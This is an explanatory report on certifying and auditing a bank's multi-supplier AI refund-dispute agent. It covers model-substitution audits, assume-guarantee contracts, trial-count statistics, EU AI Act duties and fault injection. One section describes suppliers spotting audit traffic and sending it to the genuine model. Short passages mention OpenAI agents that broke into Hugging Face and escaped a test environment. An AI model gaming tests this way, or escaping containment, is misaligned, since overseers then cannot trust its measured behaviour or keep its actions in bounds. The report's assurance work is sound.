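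That 85% applies to the 218 of 272 model pairs whose fingerprints were distinct enough. The other 54 pairs were mostly closely related models, which are also the most likely to be substituted for each other. IRIS is also designed to ignore changes to temperature or reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering), on the grounds that they earn a dishonest gateway no extra profit. These changes would still matter to the bank, since a model that reasons less may misread the bank's refund policy more often.

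*Ventor-QTest*, the audit that distinguished all six outside hosts from DeepSeek's own service, sends each host 600 one-word requests and compares how often each answer appears with the official model's probabilities. A second part scores 20 long outputs from each host to find occasional severe deviations. The audit tests only text generation, so a host could pass and still garble the format in which the dispute agent asks for a refund.

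### When the supplier recognises the test

A supplier can cheat more effectively by classifying each request than by mixing models at random. It can send anything that looks like an audit to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. A test that uses a fixed public set of prompts is useless against a supplier that keeps a list of them. Secret prompts only delay the problem, because the supplier sees each one as soon as the tester sends it and can learn the pattern. For example, requests for single letters or random digits are easy to distinguish from a customer's complaint about a parcel.

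Zhu and colleagues' use of ordinary prompts partly solves this problem, but the bank's provider can do better by replaying real past disputes, with the names changed, amid its normal traffic. A supplier would then have to recognise the test from its timing or repetition. Still, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can catch a supplier that recognises audit traffic perfectly.

Suppliers can also obstruct tests without meaning to cheat. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from some models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

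Hardware offers stronger evidence. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and issue a signed record of exactly which code and weights they loaded. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small model with 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the first word took 16% longer to arrive. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and the host has to agree to offer the service. The record proves which model ran, but not that the model handled the dispute correctly. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, say that evidence from outside suppliers should be verifiable and up to date, and that remote verification is still an open problem.

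### Promises that depend on other promises

The provider can use assume-guarantee reasoning to state what will hold if its suppliers change nothing, though it can't guarantee that they won't. Each component has a contract with an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behaviour. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example similar to the bank's, in which the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit as long as a policy service supplies valid authorisation data.

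Formally, A and G are sets of possible behaviours. A component M meets its contract if everything it can do falls inside G or outside A:

M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

Once the assumption behind a component's guarantee fails, the component can do anything without breaking its contract, which matters a great deal to the buyer. If the policy service sends a wrong limit and the agent overpays a thousand customers, the agent's guarantee still formally holds.

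Contracts can be combined only if another component's guarantee or someone's direct check ensures each assumption. Suppose the provider guarantees that its code makes correct refund requests if the payments tool takes amounts in cents, and the payments company guarantees that the tool does. The provider can then drop that assumption from the combined contract. If the payments company guarantees nothing about units, the assumption stays, and the provider has to pass it on to the bank.

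Two providers' guarantees can be circular. Suppose the filter company guarantees its filter on well-formed text, and the model company guarantees well-formed text as long as the filter has cleaned the input. If both components fail at once, neither company has broken its guarantee, because the condition for each guarantee was not met. Circular guarantees are sound only if each one holds for one step longer than the other has held, and someone must also establish that the first step is safe.

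*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees in stages. It joins two modules, checks the result, and treats the pair as a single module in the next stage. If a payments company later changes its access policy, the provider can use the record of which proof relies on which condition to find the guarantees that depended on the old policy and recheck only those.

For a language model, an absolute assumption such as "the model never misreads the policy" would be false on the first day and would leave the certificate empty. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts with probabilities. A simple version needs only addition. Let g be the chain's failure rate on disputes where every assumption holds, and a₁ to a₅ the shares of disputes on which each supplier's assumption fails. Even if every broken assumption led to a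 failure, the reliability would satisfy

R ≥ 1 − g − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅)

Monitoring keeps the a's small. Suppose the hosted model changes 0.86 times a year, the average in the 189-endpoint study, and the provider takes the agent offline as soon as it notices a change. If it notices after a day, the agent runs on an untested model 0.24% of the time. If it tests once a month and so notices after 15 days on average, the share is 3.5%. With g at 2% and the other four suppliers' assumptions failing on 0.2% of disputes each, the provider can promise about 97% reliability with daily detection but only about 94% for the same agent with monthly tests.

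### A conditional certificate for the dispute agent

A conditional certificate states that a system meets a standard if certain listed assumptions about other components hold. The example below, including its figures, is invented, and it is strictly speaking a declaration rather than a certificate.

The provider declares that configuration 14 of the dispute agent mishandles at most 2% of disputes as long as the assumptions below hold. The claim covers disputes in English from the bank's retail customers, of which 75% to 85% concern double charges and the rest concern undelivered goods. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

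The agent fails if it refunds the wrong amount, refuses a refund that the policy allows, or tells a customer something false about the case. Handing a case to staff counts as a success if staff receive no more than 15% of disputes.

| Supplier | Fixed version | Assumption | Provider's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Model dated 1 September 2026 | The company neither alters nor withdraws this version | Daily reading of the changelog |
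| Hosting company | Named inference engine and precision | Every request reaches this configuration, even at busy times | Hourly one-word queries; 100 past disputes replayed each night |
| Search company | Ranking method 6 | The right policy passage is among the first five results | 50 queries with known answers each hour |
| Payments company | Interface version 3 | Amounts are in cents, and each accepted refund happens exactly once | Comparison of every refund with the account record |
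| Filter company | Filter 2.4, medium strictness | The filter blocks under 1% of harmless messages and misses under 5% of harmful ones | 1,000 sample messages each day |

The certificate becomes void if a supplier announces a change or a check detects one, if the provider changes its code or the model's instructions, or if the bank adds a tool, a language or a permission. It also becomes void if the mix of disputes stays outside the stated range for a week, or if any check stops for more than a day. Otherwise, it expires after six months.

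**Afterwards.** The agent sends every dispute to staff until the provider has retested the chain and issued a new certificate.

The bank learns much more from a document like this than from "97% reliable", but it has to monitor the mix of disputes and its own changes to permissions, because only the bank knows them. The certificate may also often be void. If all five suppliers changed as often as the average hosted model (nobody seems to have measured how often other kinds of supplier change), one of them would change roughly every 12 weeks. With two weeks for each retest, the certificate would be in force about 86% of the time.

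The provider could make the certificate last longer by writing vaguer assumptions, but those would be of little use to the bank. An assumption is useful only if somebody can check it before the harm is done, and "the model performs substantially as before" is almost impossible to disprove.

### What suppliers promise, and what the law requires

The certificate depends on suppliers keeping versions fixed and announcing changes. The provider therefore needs contracts that require this, but the usual terms are less helpful. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions*, a seller may accept responsibility for errors from components it controls but disclaim the outputs of models it licenses. It may also promise that its own tool complies with AI law but not that the licensed model does.

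Audit rights tend to cover only the company a customer contracts with, so the bank can often inspect the provider but not the model company. Loeb & Loeb suggests that customers should at least get the provider to commit to making good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights, or to passing on whatever reports the model company makes available. Those reports can also have gaps, since auditors in finance may leave subcontractors out. The suggestion is a law firm's advice about common terms, not a survey of signed contracts, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms.

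The European Union's AI Act puts some of these duties into law. Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The seller of the dispute agent therefore counts as the provider of the whole product. The bank would become the provider instead if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or used an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

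Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. It sets no notice period for suppliers' changes, so the provider still has to negotiate one.

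These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Under a separate duty that has applied since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on these models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do. Many open-source models are exempt.

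Even after 2027, Article 25 may be of little use for the dispute agent. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, but a refund for a double charge is not a credit decision, so the agent probably falls outside the category. If the bank used the same system to judge loan applications, the Article 25 duties would apply.

Suppliers may have a legal reason to avoid involvement in high-risk products. Draft European Commission guidance, summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, says that companies offering general-purpose systems such as model APIs should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documents and contracts, or they take on the high-risk duties themselves. A model company that follows this advice avoids those duties, but it also tells providers not to build the products for which they would most need its help.

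### If the provider runs the model itself

A provider can avoid many of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. It can then record a digital fingerprint of the weights, fix the inference engine and the precision, and change nothing without a new test. It can do the same with an open-source search index and filter. Suppliers then can't change these components without the provider knowing, and the provider controls five of the six components instead of one.

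Moving a model to different hardware seems to matter much less than having another company host it. Zhu and colleagues ran three models with the same weights on two kinds of graphics processor, and their test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. For one of those models, Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 96% and 99% at two commercial hosts. A model's exact probabilities still vary slightly with the software and with the other requests the machine is handling, so the provider has to test under realistic load.

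A provider can certify how often a chain fails even if the chain includes a model the provider didn't train and can't explain, because measuring the failure rate doesn't require knowing why failures happen. If the provider then keeps the configuration fixed, the measured rate holds as long as the mix of disputes stays the same. Manufacturers routinely vouch for products full of bought-in parts, although in aviation regulators approve many of those parts separately.

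The provider can also accept liability for every wrong refund, whichever component caused it. That gives the provider a reason to measure honestly, and the bank no longer has to work out which company to blame. But liability doesn't make the agent more reliable, and it protects the bank only to the extent that the provider can pay. It also doesn't help a customer who never notices that her refund was too small.

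Self-hosting a large model requires expensive hardware. According to Wu and colleagues, the official guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, gives 16 high-end processors as the minimum for running its 8-bit version with long inputs. The provider also becomes responsible for repairs and security updates, and must test the system again after each one because the configuration has changed. This may be worthwhile for a company that handles millions of disputes, but a small one would probably do better to rent a fixed version and monitor it.

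The provider can't move the payments tool in-house, because the money is in other companies' systems. It can test refunds in the practice environment, but that environment may not behave like the real one when a card has expired or the shop has already sent the money back. The provider can therefore certify what its agent requests, but not what happens next. The contracts in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also cover only the agent's side, since they describe the sequence of tool calls it makes. The refund limit in the provider's code likewise applies only to requests. Whether the customer receives the right amount also depends on the payments company, the card network and the shop's records.

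The provider can narrow the gap by reading the account after each refund and alerting staff if the amount is wrong. It should set a deadline, such as five days, for the refund to arrive. Without a deadline, no one could ever show that the promise of a refund had been broken, because the money might still come later.

This works for one payments tool with a documented interface. But some agents search the web or choose from hundreds of tools while they run, so their provider can't list its suppliers in advance or write an assumption for each. The provider could still certify limits that its own code enforces, such as a maximum payment or a list of forbidden actions. It could also restrict the agent to tools the provider has tested. If the agent may use any tool it finds, however, the provider has no fixed chain to certify.

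## How many trials does a reliability claim need?

According to its certificate, the dispute agent mishandles at most 2% of disputes. To support that figure, the provider has to run the whole agent on test disputes, judge each outcome and count the failures. The number of test disputes needed depends on p, the failure rate the provider wants to rule out.

An agent that fails at rate p gets through one dispute with probability 1 − p, and through n independent disputes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider needs n to be large enough that such an agent would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

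(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3/p. A claim of 2% takes 149 disputes without a failure.

If the agent fails one dispute, the provider needs to test it on more disputes. An agent with failure rate p fails at most one of n disputes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%.

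| Claimed failure rate | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails | Cost if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | $600 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | $1,200 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | $12,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | $120,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | $1.2 million |

The costs use invented prices. Each dispute takes 100,000 tokens at $5 per million, or 50 cents, and five minutes of a trained reviewer's time at $42 an hour, or $3.50. Most of the money goes to people who judge outcomes, and even heavy runs would do little to change that. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) reports that three of 72 trials of an agent on command-line tasks used more than 260,000 tokens each, which would cost about $1.30 per trial at the same price.

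The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% probability of being better than p. Small tests can miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety benchmark.

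Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that mishandles 1% of disputes, half the promised limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 149 without a failure. A test of about 590 disputes that allows six failures supports the same 2% claim, and this agent would pass it about 62% of the time. But the provider has to choose the plan in advance. For example, a provider might aim for 2,995 clean trials, then extend the test to about 4,740 if it sees one failure. An agent that fails on exactly 0.1% of disputes would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise the figure again.

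A test can also end without an answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a procedure with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, 50 trials leave open whether an agent succeeds at least 85% of the time.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of tasks. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and meeting the 95% standard takes about 3/λ hours without failure. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

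Running many copies at once does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Ten thousand copies would run for 114 years, on average, before the first failure. One shortcut they examined is to extrapolate from debugging, since the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

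The other shortcut is N-version programming, which reaches such low rates only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible test can establish that they do. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But the true rate could be once in ten million hours, more than 300 times higher, and a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure.

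Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They began with an observer who knows nothing about a system and asked what that observer should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds are even that it will last as long again as it already has. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours has to watch a billion hours first.

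Self-driving cars pose the same difficulty, though the failure rate involved is less extreme. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one could support a similar claim about injuries.

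The dispute agent is easier to test than an aircraft because the provider can run thousands of disputes in parallel. In their 2011 follow-up, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubts about such tests concern the test equipment and the oracle that judges the outcomes.

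### Why trials of an AI chain count for less

The formula needs independent trials, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. An agent that misreads a dispute once will probably misread it again. The formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges applies here too, with ρ now the correlation between two runs of the same task. With m runs of each task, N runs in total are worth roughly

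N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 disputes five times each and ρ is 0.5, which is within the range that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured for agents. The 5,000 runs are worth 5,000/3, or about 1,667 trials. If none fails, they support a claim of about 0.18%, not the 0.06% that 5,000 independent trials would support. More repetition hardly helps, because 1,000 disputes can never be worth more than 2,000 trials at this correlation. Kaur points out that the formula is only an approximation. A cautious provider would count disputes instead of runs and claim 0.3%.

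A fixed budget is usually better spent on new tasks than on repeated runs of the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which 100 tasks run four times each have a 68% lower standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) than ten tasks run 40 times each. New tasks can help less if they are related. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after he accounted for questions that shared a passage. The same problem would arise with 500 disputes involving the same bankrupt shop.

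The test disputes may also differ from those in real use. Suppose the provider runs 2,995 disputes without failure, but 0.5% of real disputes are of a kind missing from the test set. The agent might fail on all of these, so the provider can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, and a larger test with the same gap could never bring that figure below 0.5%. Such gaps can be large. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. Those sets imitate attackers, so they may represent attacks well, but a test on them without failures does not establish how a model behaves in ordinary use.

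Graders sometimes miss failures and sometimes mark good outcomes as failures. If a grader misses a fifth of failures at random, the provider needs about 3,740 clean trials for a 0.1% claim instead of 2,995. If the grader also marks 1% of good outcomes as failures, the test will produce dozens of false alarms, and somebody has to check each one. Systematic errors are worse. When the grader and the agent both misunderstand the same clause of the refund policy, no number of trials will expose the mistake.

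Each update to a component also weakens the earlier evidence. Suppose 29,956 clean trials have supported a claimed failure rate of 0.01%, and the model company then releases a new version. A 1% chance that the new version raises the failure rate to 10% would add 0.1 percentage points to the expected failure rate, ten times the rate the provider had established. The same applies to repairs. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that only a long run without failure can show that a fix did none.

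A provider that restarts the count after every change has to pay for a new test each time. If suppliers' changes void the certificate every 12 weeks, as in the earlier example, a 0.1% claim costs about $52,000 a year at the prices above, and a 0.01% claim costs more than $500,000.

### Getting by with fewer trials

Many statisticians would object that a provider rarely starts from ignorance. It knows how the agent works and how similar products have performed. Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with test results, but the conclusion can depend heavily on the details of the prior belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a conservative version. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε, and the method takes the worst result consistent with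 it. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the provider is 80% confident, before testing, that the agent fails on at most 0.01% of disputes. By this formula, it needs about 1,730 clean trials to become 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. With 90% prior confidence it needs about 830, and with 50% about 3,270, which is more than the ordinary test requires. (The comparison is loose, because this confidence is a probability about the agent and the ordinary kind is not.)

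Good prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing. By another formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if all n earlier products of a development process succeeded, someone with no other evidence should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier agents, all similar to this one and known to have met the 0.01% target, a record few AI companies could have.

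The provider can also choose its test cases more carefully. In the earlier example, the agent failed on 1% of double charges and 10% of undelivered goods, and undelivered goods made up 20% of disputes. If the provider raises the share of undelivered goods in the test to 43% and corrects for this afterwards, it needs about 28% fewer trials for the same precision. This works when the tester expects failures and knows roughly where they occur. It can weaken a claim based on a clean record. If half of 2,995 clean trials concern undelivered goods, too few concern double charges, and the provider can only claim a failure rate below 0.16% instead of below 0.1%.

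Concentrating on rare, dangerous cases can reduce the number of trials far more. Suppose the agent can fail only when the shop's records contradict the bank's, which happens in 0.1% of disputes. To show that the agent fails in fewer than 0.01% of all disputes, the provider needs to show only that it fails in fewer than 10% of these, and 29 trials without a failure are enough. But this reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the agent never fails in other disputes, which the 29 trials don't test.

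Testers can also divide a long task into steps and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) analyses this method for dangerous tasks that an agent should not be able to complete. In one example, an agent fails all ten trials at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 trials show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the tester's prepared starting point, and the trials cannot confirm this assumption.

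Monitoring the agent in use avoids an artificial test mix, because the trials are real disputes. If the bank handles 10,000 a month, three months without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, as long as nothing changes and somebody checks every outcome. But customers suffer any failures. The bank can limit the harm by starting with small refunds and extending the agent's authority as it handles more disputes without a failure.

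The records also have to be detailed enough to show how the system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record a safety monitor's failures but not whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. Even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For each failure, the bank should therefore record whether the agent overpaid, underpaid or misinformed the customer.

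### Claims that need an argument from design

Some claims are better supported by the way a system works than by a count of its failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a low-cost model doing airline customer-service tasks. The model succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all five attempts for only 8% of tasks. When it broke the airline's policy, no error message appeared, so an operator would not have known to try again. The proposed remedy is a gate, ordinary code that blocks a specified forbidden action every time the agent attempts it. The provider's refund limit is such a gate, and a change in the mix of disputes does not weaken it.

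Littlewood and Strigini point out that such an argument can also be wrong, because the proof may contain errors or its formal description of the system and its surroundings may not match reality. The provider's tests of the gate should therefore look for ways around it, such as a refund in another currency or two simultaneous refunds for one charge.

The failure rate at which testing stops being enough depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. Readers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but in 2011 they denied setting one.

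For the dispute agent, a few hundred well-chosen disputes can support a claimed failure rate of 1% or 2%, and the provider can repeat the test after every change. A claim of 0.1% is feasible if the grading is very good and the test set covers nearly every kind of dispute. A claim of 0.01% probably requires months of monitored use without any change to the system, which suppliers may not allow. If the bank wants assurance that the agent will empty an account in, say, fewer than one in a million disputes, it needs limits in code and staff approval for large payments. Those limits don't cover the agent's reading of a customer's story, so the bank has to accept the higher failure rates that testing can support for that part.

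## How would an outsider test the whole chain?

Suppose the bank asks an independent laboratory to check the provider's claim that the dispute agent mishandles at most 2% of disputes. A few hundred test disputes are enough to check this claim. Making sure that they go through the same chain as real disputes, and that the laboratory marks them correctly, is harder. When the agent gets one wrong, the laboratory should be able to name the component at fault. The laboratory made none of the six components and depends on their owners for most of what it wants to see.

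### Drawing the boundary

The laboratory starts by writing down the claim, the version of each component, the definition of a failure and the conditions the test leaves out. The provider's certificate contains most of this, but it lists only the companies the provider deals with directly. The filter company may rent its model from someone else, and the payments company depends on a card network. The laboratory can find such dependencies by following a few disputes from the first message to the customer's account and noting every outside service that responds. It can also ask each component's owner for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. Bills of materials for AI also list models and datasets.

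Research on AI audits has paid little attention to components that the auditor can't reach because another company controls them. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements for audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. None of the 43 dealt specifically with such components. Two practitioners raised the problem, and the researchers added a 44th requirement, under which an audit should list the external models, data, software, services and infrastructure that the system depends on, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. The practitioners never rated it, and the researchers have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

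If the laboratory overlooks a dependency, the results may shift from one week to the next even though no listed component has changed.

The procedure in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) covers people as well as software. It includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and interview questions for each of those people. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and describe their evidence as early. With six owners to deal with, the laboratory needs a table like this anyway to know whom to ask for permission.

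### Getting permission

The provider can allow tests of its own code, and the bank can allow the use of its policy documents, but neither can consent for a supplier. Whether the laboratory needs a supplier's consent depends on the contracts and on what it wants to do. Ordinary disputes sent through the finished product look like normal use, which the provider's existing contracts may well allow. Overloading a service, trying to break the filter or reading a supplier's logs goes beyond normal use.

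| What the laboratory wants to do | Who should agree |
|---|---|
| Send ordinary disputes through the product | Provider and bank; a supplier too if its terms restrict testing |
| Use past customer messages | Bank, within data-protection law |
| Simulate a supplier's failure inside the provider's code | Provider |
| Overload or attack a supplier's service | That supplier, and any company whose machines it runs on |
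| Read a supplier's logs or settings | That supplier |
| Publish results about one component | That supplier, if its terms restrict publication |

The laboratory can avoid some refusals by simulating failures. To test how the agent handles a payments tool that stops responding, it can block the tool's reply inside the provider's code, without interfering with the payments company's machines.

Permission can also come with conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

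Even a permitted test can disturb the live product. If the laboratory sends attack messages through the provider's usual account, a supplier's automatic abuse checks might suspend the account and cut off real customers. A separate account avoids this but makes it easier for the supplier to recognise the test traffic and treat it differently.

### Building a copy to test on

The laboratory can't send hundreds of invented disputes through the bank's real accounts, so it needs a copy of the agent that moves no real money. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters, tool connections and memory of earlier conversations. It also recommends isolating the copy from live systems. That isolation can fail, as it did when the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment.

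The payments tool is probably the hardest component to copy, because its practice version may not behave like the real one. A tester can check the copy by replaying a few hundred past disputes whose outcomes the bank knows. If the live agent paid 70% of them and the copy pays 80%, the two chains probably differ somewhere.

The test can also be wrong. τ-bench is a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of its 50 original airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If every error had turned a correct answer into a failure, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents they tested. Most agents' confidence also looked more justified, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent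 look overconfident.

To avoid this, two people who know the bank's policy should decide each test dispute separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and then discuss any they disagree on. If several unrelated agents later give the same "wrong" answer to a dispute, somebody should recheck the answer key. The agents may still share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong.

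The laboratory should grade the agent's handling of each dispute by the final state of the customer's account, as τ-bench does with its database, and then compare the account with what the agent told the customer. The agent can take an unexpected route to the right refund, but it fails if it announces a refund it never made.

### Running each dispute several times

An agent can handle a dispute correctly on Monday and mishandle the same dispute on Tuesday. Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

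pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers then average over the tasks. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80% of disputes and always fails on the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of succeeding on each one.

| | Success on one attempt | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

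Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works. A bank acts on the first attempt, so a high pass@5 helps it little. Both agents have the same end-to-end reliability, but the bank could learn which kinds of dispute agent A gets wrong and send those to staff. It can't do that with agent B, which can fail on any dispute and may treat two customers with identical complaints differently.

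Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency. If pᵢ is the share of successful runs on task i, and there are n tasks, then

C = [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2pₙ − 1)²] / n

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Over many runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Inconsistent agents score too high when the number of runs is small. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score about 0.2 on average.

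Outcome consistency is one of the study's twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
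| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
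| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare but serious harm. Their combined safety score has a similar weakness, because an agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, still scores 0.99.

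The 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, attempted each task five times. The tasks were the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Over about 24 months of model releases, reliability rose only slightly, mainly on τ-bench. Overall reliability hardly rose on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both sets.

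The separate dimensions are more useful to the bank than the overall score. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request lowered accuracy considerably for some models on GAIA, but not much for most leading models on τ-bench, where the tools leave fewer ways to go wrong. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The bank would need that ability if it wanted the agent to pass doubtful cases to staff.

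These results have two limits besides the single scaffold per benchmark and the age of the models. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to identify rule violations and rate their severity, and it could have missed some. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in products. The laboratory can still use the metrics, as long as it applies them to the whole chain.

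### Breaking things on purpose

Testers cause faults deliberately because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Few agent benchmarks inject faults in this way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines injected faults with repeated runs and altered inputs. Of the six earlier benchmarks it compares itself with, only one measured consistency and only one injected faults, and then only partially.

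For the dispute agent, the laboratory might try the following:

| Component | Injected fault | Sign that the agent copes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reply stops halfway | The code acts on an incomplete refund order |
| Hosting | Long delay | The customer writes again and the agent opens a second dispute |
| Document search | Last year's refund policy | A confident answer that cites the old policy |
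| Payments tool | "Success", although no money moves | The agent announces a refund and the account stays the same |
| Safety filter | No response | An unchecked message reaches the customer |
| Application code | Crash just after a refund request | A second refund after the restart |

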